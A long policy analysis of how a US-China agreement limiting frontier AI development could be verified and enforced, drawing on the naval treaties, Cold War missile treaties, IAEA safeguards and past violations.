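| Military and intelligence work | Records of what shared data centres run | Both |
| Power, cooling and security systems | Walking through the building | Anyone planning sabotage or theft |

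Model weights are the most valuable item. The MIRI draft would let inspectors request copies of them, which an American company would probably see as giving them to a competitor. Baker and colleagues note that governments negotiating over inspections have historically worried more about military secrets than about trade secrets. The two are hard to separate in frontier AI, because a company's best training method may also be its country's main advantage.

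A large data centre's weak points are easier to hide than its location, which satellites can find. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors could learn what hardware a site uses, where it is vulnerable and what security systems protect it. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a country losing a race to superintelligence might attack its rival's data centres, inspectors' findings could help either country plan such an attack. Even designing the inspection equipment together could be risky, since it might require each country to explain its chips to the other.

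### China's grounds for suspicion

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but it is consistent with how Chinese officials behaved in Geneva in 2024, when they turned the conversation to export controls.

China could reasonably suspect that inspections would help the United States enforce its export controls. Washington restricts the sale of AI chips to China, and under a restraint agreement China would have to tell Washington how many it has. An honest list would include smuggled chips, and American officials could use it to find smuggling routes and judge how well the controls were working. Like the British Admiralty, Chinese officials might also prefer that a rival not know how few chips they have.

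American writing does little to calm these fears. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want Washington to deny China chips, cloud services, software and skilled people as broadly as possible. They are not officials, but in September Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by a lot and would "keep it that way", according to CBS News.

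Chinese officials have spoken more about the terms of cooperation than about inspection. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said the new dialogue was based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak. A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI, quoted in War on the Rocks, warned of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to mutual trust. Neither statement rules out inspectors, but "fairness" has had a particular meaning in China's nuclear diplomacy that is discouraging for inspection.

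In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. The United States had thousands of warheads and China had hundreds, so this was a refusal. It also reflected China's consistent position that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Applied to AI, this principle would require the United States to give up most of its lead before China accepted any limits.

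Chinese strategists have another reason to dislike nuclear inspections. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, has argued that China's small force deterred attack because an enemy could not be sure of destroying all of it. Inspections that revealed the number and location of its weapons would weaken that protection. This is a clear example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The trade-off applies less directly to AI, because a data centre doesn't have to survive a first strike to be useful in peacetime, but it would apply more strongly if Chinese leaders came to expect sabotage.

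American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, their first in almost five years. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry suspended them, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The ministry was using the talks as leverage in a separate dispute, and it could use access to data centres in the same way.

### American grounds for suspicion

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies obeyed. They also say a country that cheats keeps learning about the forbidden technology after a country that complies has stopped. This is a serious concern for AI because American inspectors whose own laboratories had stopped frontier research might not recognise what a secret Chinese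 project was doing.

The claim that China wants treaties so that it can break them is less convincing. If it did, it would probably have shown more interest in nuclear limits, and more interest at the talks in Geneva. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it, but this is not a request for binding limits.

Espionage is easier to document. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty companies and government bodies. About four of the attacks succeeded, and the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The disclosure is one company's finding, and Dodge and Hochberg cite it in a section that they say an AI model largely wrote. In November 2026, a scandal at Nvidia involving a suspected Chinese spy threatened to overshadow the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect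 from US-China AI safety talks*, though analysts did not expect it to stop the talks.

The closest precedent for an unverified US-China promise not to steal technology is from September 2015, when Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and the remaining attacks looked more selective. American indictments of Chinese officers and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may have contributed as much as the pledge did.

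The theft then resumed, or became visible again. In late 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed, and prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies around the world on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials in Washington now believe agreements from the Obama-era cyber talks put American companies at a disadvantage.

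No inspector checked compliance with the pledge. Americans relied on security companies to find intruders in their customers' networks and on intelligence agencies to trace them. Detected intrusions fell, but that could have meant either that the thieves had stopped or that they had become more careful. The wording was also a problem. The pledge was not worthless, but its rule depended on the thief's motive, which gave victims very little to check. A stolen aircraft design can help both an air force and a manufacturer, and stolen model weights would be just as hard to classify.

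### The record of the hotlines

American officials also doubt that their Chinese counterparts would answer if an inspection raised an urgent question. In April 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, Chinese officials did not answer the American embassy's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

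Chinese officials see these episodes differently. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to keep away from China's waters and airspace. On this view, a hotline makes it safer for American forces to operate near China, where they should not be.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but CBS News found that the Chinese statement gave few details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that an AI incident channel could be useful when tensions were high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Inspections would usually be less urgent than a collision at sea. If inspectors had ten months to find a secret programme, a few hours' delay in replying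 would do no harm, but a ministry that refused for three months to discuss a missing shipment of chips would use up much of that time.

The United States is also reluctant to be inspected. In the 1980s American officials demanded missile inspections anywhere and at any time, then retreated after considering what Soviet visitors would see in American factories. Trump has said about AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

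### Can the trade-off be made milder?

If inspectors received only coded records and a pass-or-fail result, they could detect more cheating without seeing more secrets. Confidential computing and the other privacy-preserving checks aim to make this possible. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such checks would raise the maximum safe level of inspection, perhaps above the minimum needed to detect cheating.

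Daley doubts that the leaks would stop. A long series of narrow answers could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faulty chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this information with satellite images, electricity records and job advertisements, or store it until a better AI model could extract more from it. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile intelligence service.

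He also describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. During the test-ban debate, for instance, opponents correctly pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but how much this mattered depended on whether the cheat could dig the cavity unnoticed.

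The loop is plausible, but it need not prevent an agreement. The leaks Daley describes are much less dangerous than the loss of a model's weights. A government might well accept a rival guessing when it runs experiments if the rival could not copy the results. Daley suggests testing the methods jointly before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades.

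Each government already watches the other without permission. Coe and Vaynman expect better satellites and sensors to make more agreements possible, because inspectors would have less left to find out. But satellites reveal little about what AI chips are doing, and inspections to find that out would be the most intrusive.

Governments could instead avoid some inspections by banning a broader category of technology. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have avoided inspecting vehicle factories by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though the economic loss would probably have been too great. Closing all large AI data centres would involve a similar trade-off.

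A cheaper remedy, which Scher and Thiergart recommend, is to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing. Inspectors could then examine a commercial site without learning military secrets. But the armed forces would still want AI of their own. If the agreement exempted their data centres, those would be the obvious places to hide a covert project. Inspecting them would bring back the trade-off between verification and secrecy, in its most severe form.

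Inspection can also bring rewards. Harack and colleagues note that international nuclear safeguards made civilian nuclear trade easier, because sellers had some assurance that buyers would not use the technology for weapons. The United States could similarly sell advanced chips to Chinese data centres that accepted monitoring. This would address part of China's complaint about export controls and give its companies a reason to want inspectors. But an American president would have to strengthen China's computing industry in exchange for being able to monitor it.

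## How did earlier limits on ships and missiles hold up, and how did they end?

Rival governments have accepted limits on their most valued weapons before. These agreements mostly held while they were in force, and they usually ended because a government openly left or let them expire. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites alone to check compliance. Fifteen years later, they agreed to a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile bases. An older naval agreement had no inspectors.

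### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The prospects for such a deal had seemed slight, according to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022). The treaty allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers and, with a few exceptions, barred work on new capital ships until November 1931.

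The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22 required large sacrifices. The Americans gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, the British 591,000 and the Japanese 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog. Japan accepted a lower limit than the other two partly because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened it. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* attributes this reasoning to Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation.

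The treaty had no inspectors. Each navy told the others each replacement ship's start and completion dates, displacement and main dimensions. A navy that gave up a ship had six months to make it useless for war, for instance by removing the guns and ammunition, and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The arrangement was workable because spies could watch the shipyards. Tonnage was harder to check, since the official measure left out fuel and some of the water on board, and other navies had to rely on the builder's figure.

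The negotiators anticipated several ways around the limits. Shipyards in the five countries could not build oversized warships for foreign customers, and owners could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. But the treaty did not limit the number of warships below 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, so the navies competed in heavy cruisers and submarines. The treaty did avert a battleship race between Britain and the United States, so Arms Control Wonk is too harsh when it calls the ten-year holiday in battleship building "a fiction" because of the competition in other ships.

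In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan concluded a second treaty in London, which also limited smaller ships. It capped each destroyer at 1,850 tons so that navies couldn't build a bigger ship and call it a destroyer, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains. France and Italy stayed out. Japan's cabinet had wanted 70% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and in smaller warships overall. It got roughly 70% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Many officers on Japan's Naval General Staff already opposed the whole policy of limitation.

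Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the UK Parliament treaty record shows that this took effect at the end of 1936. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) expressed regret but acknowledged that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says that several parties had broken the treaty by then, at least in spirit. But Japan followed the rules for leaving and gave two years' warning, and it left largely because it resented its inferior share. If an AI agreement favoured the leader to make it more stable, the other country might not accept a smaller share forever.

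### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which capped launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against them. Limiting defences could make war less likely, because a country with a good shield would have less to fear from retaliation and might be tempted to strike first.

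According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage. Each side instead relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide weapons from it. The negotiators therefore limited things that could be counted by satellite, like missile silos. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries fitted more warheads to each one, so the competition moved to weapons that were not limited, as it had with cruisers in the 1920s.

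The two governments accused each other of violations, including over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but neither alleged a massive breach of an agreement that both had ratified. Baker finds these disputes too ambiguous to show much about how well the monitoring worked.

SALT I had a term of five years. The US Senate did not ratify its successor, SALT II, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The ABM Treaty had no end date and lasted almost 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush said that it prevented the country from developing protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks" and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty ended because the United States came to want the missile defenses that the treaty banned, mainly for use against countries that had never signed it.

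### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. A total ban is easier to check than a cap, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. Any new missile built to replace them would also have needed flight tests at banned ranges, and Baker thinks monitoring those tests might have been enough to detect it.

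Each government listed its missiles and their locations and reported when it destroyed any. The other side's inspectors visited the declared sites and mostly counted objects and measured their length. They also watched the gates of a few assembly plants continuously, without going inside. Both governments relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had been in force for 26 years when the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, the 9M729. American officials later said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one. Either test could look legal by itself. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty's limit. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

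Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially by national technical means, was adequate. The evidence is thin, because the date of an accusation doesn't show when the testing began or when the Americans first noticed it.

### START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles, on which both countries' security depended much more heavily. The two governments exchanged data on where their missiles and bombers were, notified each other of changes, and shared the signals that missiles transmit during test flights. Inspectors checked the declarations on site. The treaty also let a government that feared for its nuclear forces in a crisis disperse them and suspend nearly all of these measures. Negotiators might want a similar clause for AI, but it would interrupt inspections when suspicion was highest.

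The SORT agreement of 2002 had no verification of its own, and its limits formally applied for a single day. American intelligence agencies could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would be expensive. Governments can keep unverified promises when they have little wish to break them, but a government that thinks its rival is close to superintelligence would be much more tempted to cheat.

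New START took effect in February 2011. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* gives its limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in all. The 800 limit included spare launchers so that neither country could quickly expand its deployed force. The treaty provided for data exchanges twice a year and 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Each country could carry out about 160 inspections over the nine years before the pandemic.

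New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile directly. Their hosts opened the missile's front end but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could see how many there were but not their design. The hashes and coded results that researchers propose for data centres are likewise meant to let inspectors check compliance without seeing secrets. Some of the treaty's checks were there for political reasons. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty no longer needed test-flight data to confirm compliance, but some senators insisted on it because it had been so important to the earlier START treaty.

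Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, The Republic, an American newspaper, reported. The American and Russian presidents extended the treaty for five years in early 2021, just before it was due to expire. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not allow American inspectors into nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response.

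Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and seems largely to have done so. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them, though it reported that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. That finding came from national technical means, which evidently remained useful without inspectors. But it was an estimate, and the Americans could no longer open a missile to check.

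In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. That day he dismissed it as "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and called for a modernised treaty, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). The State Department's findings support the charge of violation on Russia's refusal to share data, but not on the number of warheads. A day later Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL (2026) reported. China again refused to join nuclear talks.

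The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) cites reports that Washington and Moscow would keep discussing a successor agreement, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons. By the autumn, a War on the Rocks article described little interest among the great powers in new arms control agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their arsenals by loading every missile and bomber to its maximum, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months, and refilling empty missile silos would probably take several years. Gottemoeller told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started a race to add warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S.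 Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

### What ended them?

| Agreement | In force | Main checks | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Navies' own reports | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | National technical means | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | National technical means | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Data exchange, inspection, national technical means | United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
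| START | 1994–2009 | Data exchange, inspection, national technical means | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Data exchange and inspection at first; later national technical means only | Expired after Russia suspended participation |

Only the INF Treaty ended with secret cheating as a stated reason. This is encouraging, but it may make inspections look more effective than they were. Baker points out that neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than these treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether the checks would have caught such an attempt. Successful cheating may also leave no public record. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspections, so American monitoring was probably part of the reason it behaved better over missiles.

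Better inspections did not make the agreements last longer. The ABM Treaty had no inspections and lasted twice as long as New START. Verification can reassure a government that its rival is complying, but it gives the government no reason to stay in an agreement once it wants the forbidden weapon, resents its allotted share or is angry about another issue.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials tried, with some success, to keep arms control separate from their other quarrels. Russia has now rejected this approach. Sergei Ryabkov, its deputy foreign minister, said in February 2026 that even talks about nuclear stability would require "far-reaching shifts" in America's overall policy towards Russia. China also linked arms control to a wider dispute when it suspended nuclear talks in 2024 because of Taiwan.

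### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

Baker, who later led the study of six layers of verification, argues that many of them do. His claim covers only rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He thinks that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking such rules would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Researchers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start with a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. He does not address whether governments would want an agreement.

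A more pessimistic article in War on the Rocks argues that AI's many civilian uses make cheating hard to detect, and that governments will be unwilling to disclose what their systems can do. It adds that rapid progress and uncertainty about AI's military value should make them reluctant to accept any constraint. This last point is plausible but not decisive. In 1922 nobody knew how important aircraft carriers would become, and five naval powers capped them anyway. However, the caps left room to build more, and existing carriers were classed as experimental so that they could be replaced at any age.

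AI chips can be counted, like missiles, and their production is more concentrated than that of uranium. But there are far more chips than missiles. New START covered 800 launchers on each side, while China alone may have chips equivalent to 5 million H100s. Small errors also matter more with chips. Losing track of 1% of 1,550 warheads would leave about 15 missing, which a country with hundreds of its own warheads safe at sea could tolerate. During a full pause on AI, a hidden project with well under 1% of the world's chips might overtake everyone else.

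Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from counting missiles. A missile's size and test flights make its range and purpose fairly clear, but a chip provides no such clues. Uranium enrichment leaves distinctive particles that inspectors can find afterwards, while AI training has no known equivalent trace.

A president can order missiles destroyed because the armed forces own them, but companies own most AI chips. Nuclear power is therefore the better precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects commercial plants in dozens of countries. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-armed states eased this fear by volunteering their commercial plants for inspection. The United States and China could do something similar if other countries had to accept inspections too.

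Battleship and missile technology also changed slowly enough for a fixed limit to stay useful for years. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. If AI training methods improve threefold a year, after eight years a developer could get about 6,600 times as much from the same computing power (3^8). A limit on AI would need review every few months.

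Scrapping a battleship or a missile saves money and costs civilians almost nothing. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres could cost no more than nuclear safeguards do, if the rules covered only large-scale development. But the limit itself could cost much more by depriving companies and their customers of better models, whereas nuclear safeguards came with access to a useful technology.

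Missile treaties differ most from an AI agreement in how quickly a violation could produce a decisive advantage. Russia could test a banned missile for years and still be unable to disarm the United States, because American submarines would survive an attack. The United States could therefore tolerate slow detection. A government that secretly resumed AI training might overtake a paused rival within a year, and no one has identified anything that would protect the rival as the submarines protected the United States.

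The IAEA works to tighter deadlines than the missile inspectors did. It visits sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material there into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. In Gan's example of an AI pause, neither government would pay for monitoring of roughly that standard, although governments do pay for it in nuclear power. Critics say the agency's intervals are out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster. Inspection intervals for an AI pause could become outdated within months if the stock of chips kept growing.

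The IAEA's record also suggests that a government would cheat at secret sites rather than declared ones. No country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under full safeguards. Countries that wanted a bomb built secret facilities, as Iraq did, and the original inspection system was not designed to find them. The agency now has broader powers in many countries, but it still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services. For 2021, it had not finished assessing whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries where it had those powers. An AI inspectorate with a ten-month deadline would have to finish such assessments sooner.

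Fear made such intrusive inspections acceptable. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke's proposal assumes that governments would come to fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Baker, writing in 2023, thought they were much less worried than that and would therefore accept only less burdensome verification. Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" suggests that the American president was still much less worried in 2026.

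Baker's advice to start small has good historical support. Inspectors looked at medium-range missiles before long-range ones, and the IAEA began with research reactors. But moving from satellite monitoring to inspections of long-range missiles took 19 years, far longer than most proposals for AI would allow. The IAEA adopted changes quickly when a majority vote was enough, while changes that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. An AI treaty could therefore move faster if it let inspectors tighten their methods without new ratification, although the two governments would have to agree in advance to some inspections without knowing exactly what they would involve.

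## What happens after cheating is found?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were then arguing about how to detect secret tests under a nuclear test ban. Iklé thought they were neglecting what the injured country would do after it detected one. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can prevent or tolerate the response.

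In an earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four possible consequences of cheating: hostile world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the balance there would have been without an agreement, and military measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Restoring the balance doesn't deter much either, because a cheat who succeeds gets ahead and one who fails is no worse off than if there had never been a treaty. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured country to be visibly ready to go beyond restoring the balance, even though it would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

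Gan's example of an AI pause suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic, because discovery in time also costs the cheat the benefits of the pause. With Gan's payoffs (2.5 for keeping the pause, 3.2 for a breakout and 1.0 for a race), cheating is not worthwhile if:

chance of discovery × chance of a response ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

If the other government is certain to respond, inspectors need to discover 32% of breakouts in time to deter cheating. If the cheat thinks there is an even chance that the other government will do nothing, they need to discover 64%. If the cheat thinks the chance of a response is below 32%, even perfect inspections would not deter it. A certain punishment that cut the cheat's payoff to 0 instead of 1.0 would lower the required chance of discovery to 22%.

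### Four violations and the responses to them

The table gives the main dates in four well-known cases.

| Violation | First suspicion | Proof | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 1979 | Defector in 1989; Russian admission in 1992 | Private protests from 1990; agreement on visits in 1992 | Russia banned the programme, but its military laboratories stayed closed to visitors |
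| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 1983 | Soviet admission in 1989 | United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty | Construction stopped in 1987; dismantling followed the admission |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | By 1981 | Inspectors' discoveries in 1991 | Security Council ordered the programme's destruction in 1991 | Inspectors dismantled it, but only after Iraq had lost a war |
| North Korean nuclear programme | 1992 | Nuclear test in 2006 | Threat of sanctions, then a deal in 1994; UN sanctions in 2006 | The deal froze plutonium production for eight years but did not prevent a bomb |

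The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to send inspectors. A decade later Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had defected to Britain, described a vast secret programme. The American and British governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they wanted his cooperation on other matters. Iklé had predicted this kind of restraint, because an injured country might not want to endanger more promising long-term policies by punishing a violation. Boris Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992 and agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the visits soon stopped.

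The radar at Krasnoyarsk was much easier to see. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because one deep inside might help to guide a nationwide missile defence. American satellites found this one in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. This pressure worked because the Soviets wanted the new treaty, and because the radar was years from completion, which gave the Americans time to wait.

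Israel suspected Iraq of seeking a bomb and destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then pursued uranium enrichment in secret, while international inspectors visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That June, they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The inspectors later dismantled the programme. This was the most complete success of the four, but no one could impose such terms on the United States or China.

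In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea had probably separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States considered bombing its reactor, but in October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental, although the Security Council had only discussed new ones. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006, 14 years after the agency found the first discrepancy.

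These cases suggest that pressure on a cheater could work too slowly to protect an AI pause. The fastest success against a superpower was at Krasnoyarsk, where construction stopped four years after the site was discovered, while a follower in Gan's main example needs 12 months to catch up. Soviet leaders were also changing their country's foreign policy for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much American pressure contributed to their responses.

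### Why would the two governments dispute the evidence?

The meat story survived for years partly because it was plausible. Matthew Meselson, a respected American biologist, took it seriously. In 1994 he published a study he had led, which showed that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. In other cases American accusations have looked weak. Roberts cites the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" claims about chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the Clinton administration linked to weapons. Many allies came to distrust American evidence. Roberts adds that some must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment.

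The accused government will usually offer an innocent explanation, as Russia did in the INF dispute. Critics in the accusing country may then complain that the argument has become a substitute for action. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on the SALT negotiations, wrote that "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia" distracted Americans from their own military posture.

But some of the doubt comes from arithmetic rather than politics. Suppose that a government cheats in 2% of months. Inspectors catch half of those months and raise a false alarm in 1% of the others. The chance that any particular alarm is right is then:

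(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.505

Even if a monitoring system rarely raises false alarms, about half of its alarms will be false, because cheating is also rare. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause in which nobody cheats is 1 − 0.99^36, or 30%. If inspectors monitor both countries this way, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 52%.

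The result also depends on how suspicious the observer was beforehand. An official who thinks the rival cheats in 10% of months should be 85% sure that an alarm is right, while one who thinks it cheats in 0.2% of months should be only 9% sure. Two honest people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm, and they would find it very hard to persuade each other with that alarm alone.

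If a second, independent check with the same error rates also found a violation, the probability that cheating had occurred would rise from about 50% to 98%. If it found nothing, the probability would fall only to 34%, because the check misses half of all violations. That is too low to justify ending the agreement but too high to ignore. If false alarms were reduced to one month in a thousand, the first alarm would be right 91% of the time. For a covert project, though, the evidence may be an informant's story and some missing chips, and nobody knows the error rate of either.

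Roberts notes that American officials in the Cold War also learned to distinguish militarily significant cheating from violations that mainly cast doubt on Soviet honesty. An AI agreement would need the same distinction. An undeclared cluster of 20 chips in a university basement would break the MIRI draft's rules, but it would not justify restarting a race. However, inspectors who find 20 chips may not know whether there are another 500,000.

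### Demanding a closer look

The mildest response is a challenge inspection, in which one government demands access to a particular site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows this. The inspected country must let the inspectors inside the agreed perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may protect unrelated secrets. A large majority of the convention's Executive Council can stop a request it considers abusive. This rule would not work in an AI agreement run by the United States and China alone, because if both had to approve an inspection, the suspect could veto it.

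Four and a half days is fast enough to catch a large cluster. Heavy equipment is hard to move unnoticed, as the Iraqi trucks show, and a hidden site with 100,000 chips would also have power lines and cooling equipment. But an operator could erase training records within minutes, or replace a forbidden model with a permitted one. Inspectors might then find an undeclared data centre without learning what it had been used for. The agreement could deal with this by treating the undeclared data centre itself as a violation.

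A demand for an inspection carries little danger of escalation, which should make it credible. Yet no government is known to have used the challenge procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may face a similar demand in return. A fixed number of challenges each year, with no accusation attached, would make them more routine. The two governments would also need to agree on what a refusal means. North Korea's refusal to open two sites to inspectors in 1993 was suspicious but proved nothing, and the dispute over those sites was still unresolved when the 1994 deal collapsed.

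### Sanctions and chip denial

Iklé thought economic sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that governments would struggle to keep them up. Roberts is somewhat more optimistic that governments have learned since then, and notes that they can now aim sanctions at particular companies and that international bodies make it easier to act together.

Roberts looks to the major powers in the UN Security Council, the most important of those bodies, to enforce arms control. The Council would be of little use here because the United States and China each have a veto. Either one would have to recruit other countries one at a time to punish cheating by the other. Countries are reluctant to punish violations that don't threaten them, as Middle Eastern governments were with North Korea and East Asian governments were with Iraq. A secret race to superintelligence might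 threaten every country, but that would make recruiting easier only if other governments believed it.

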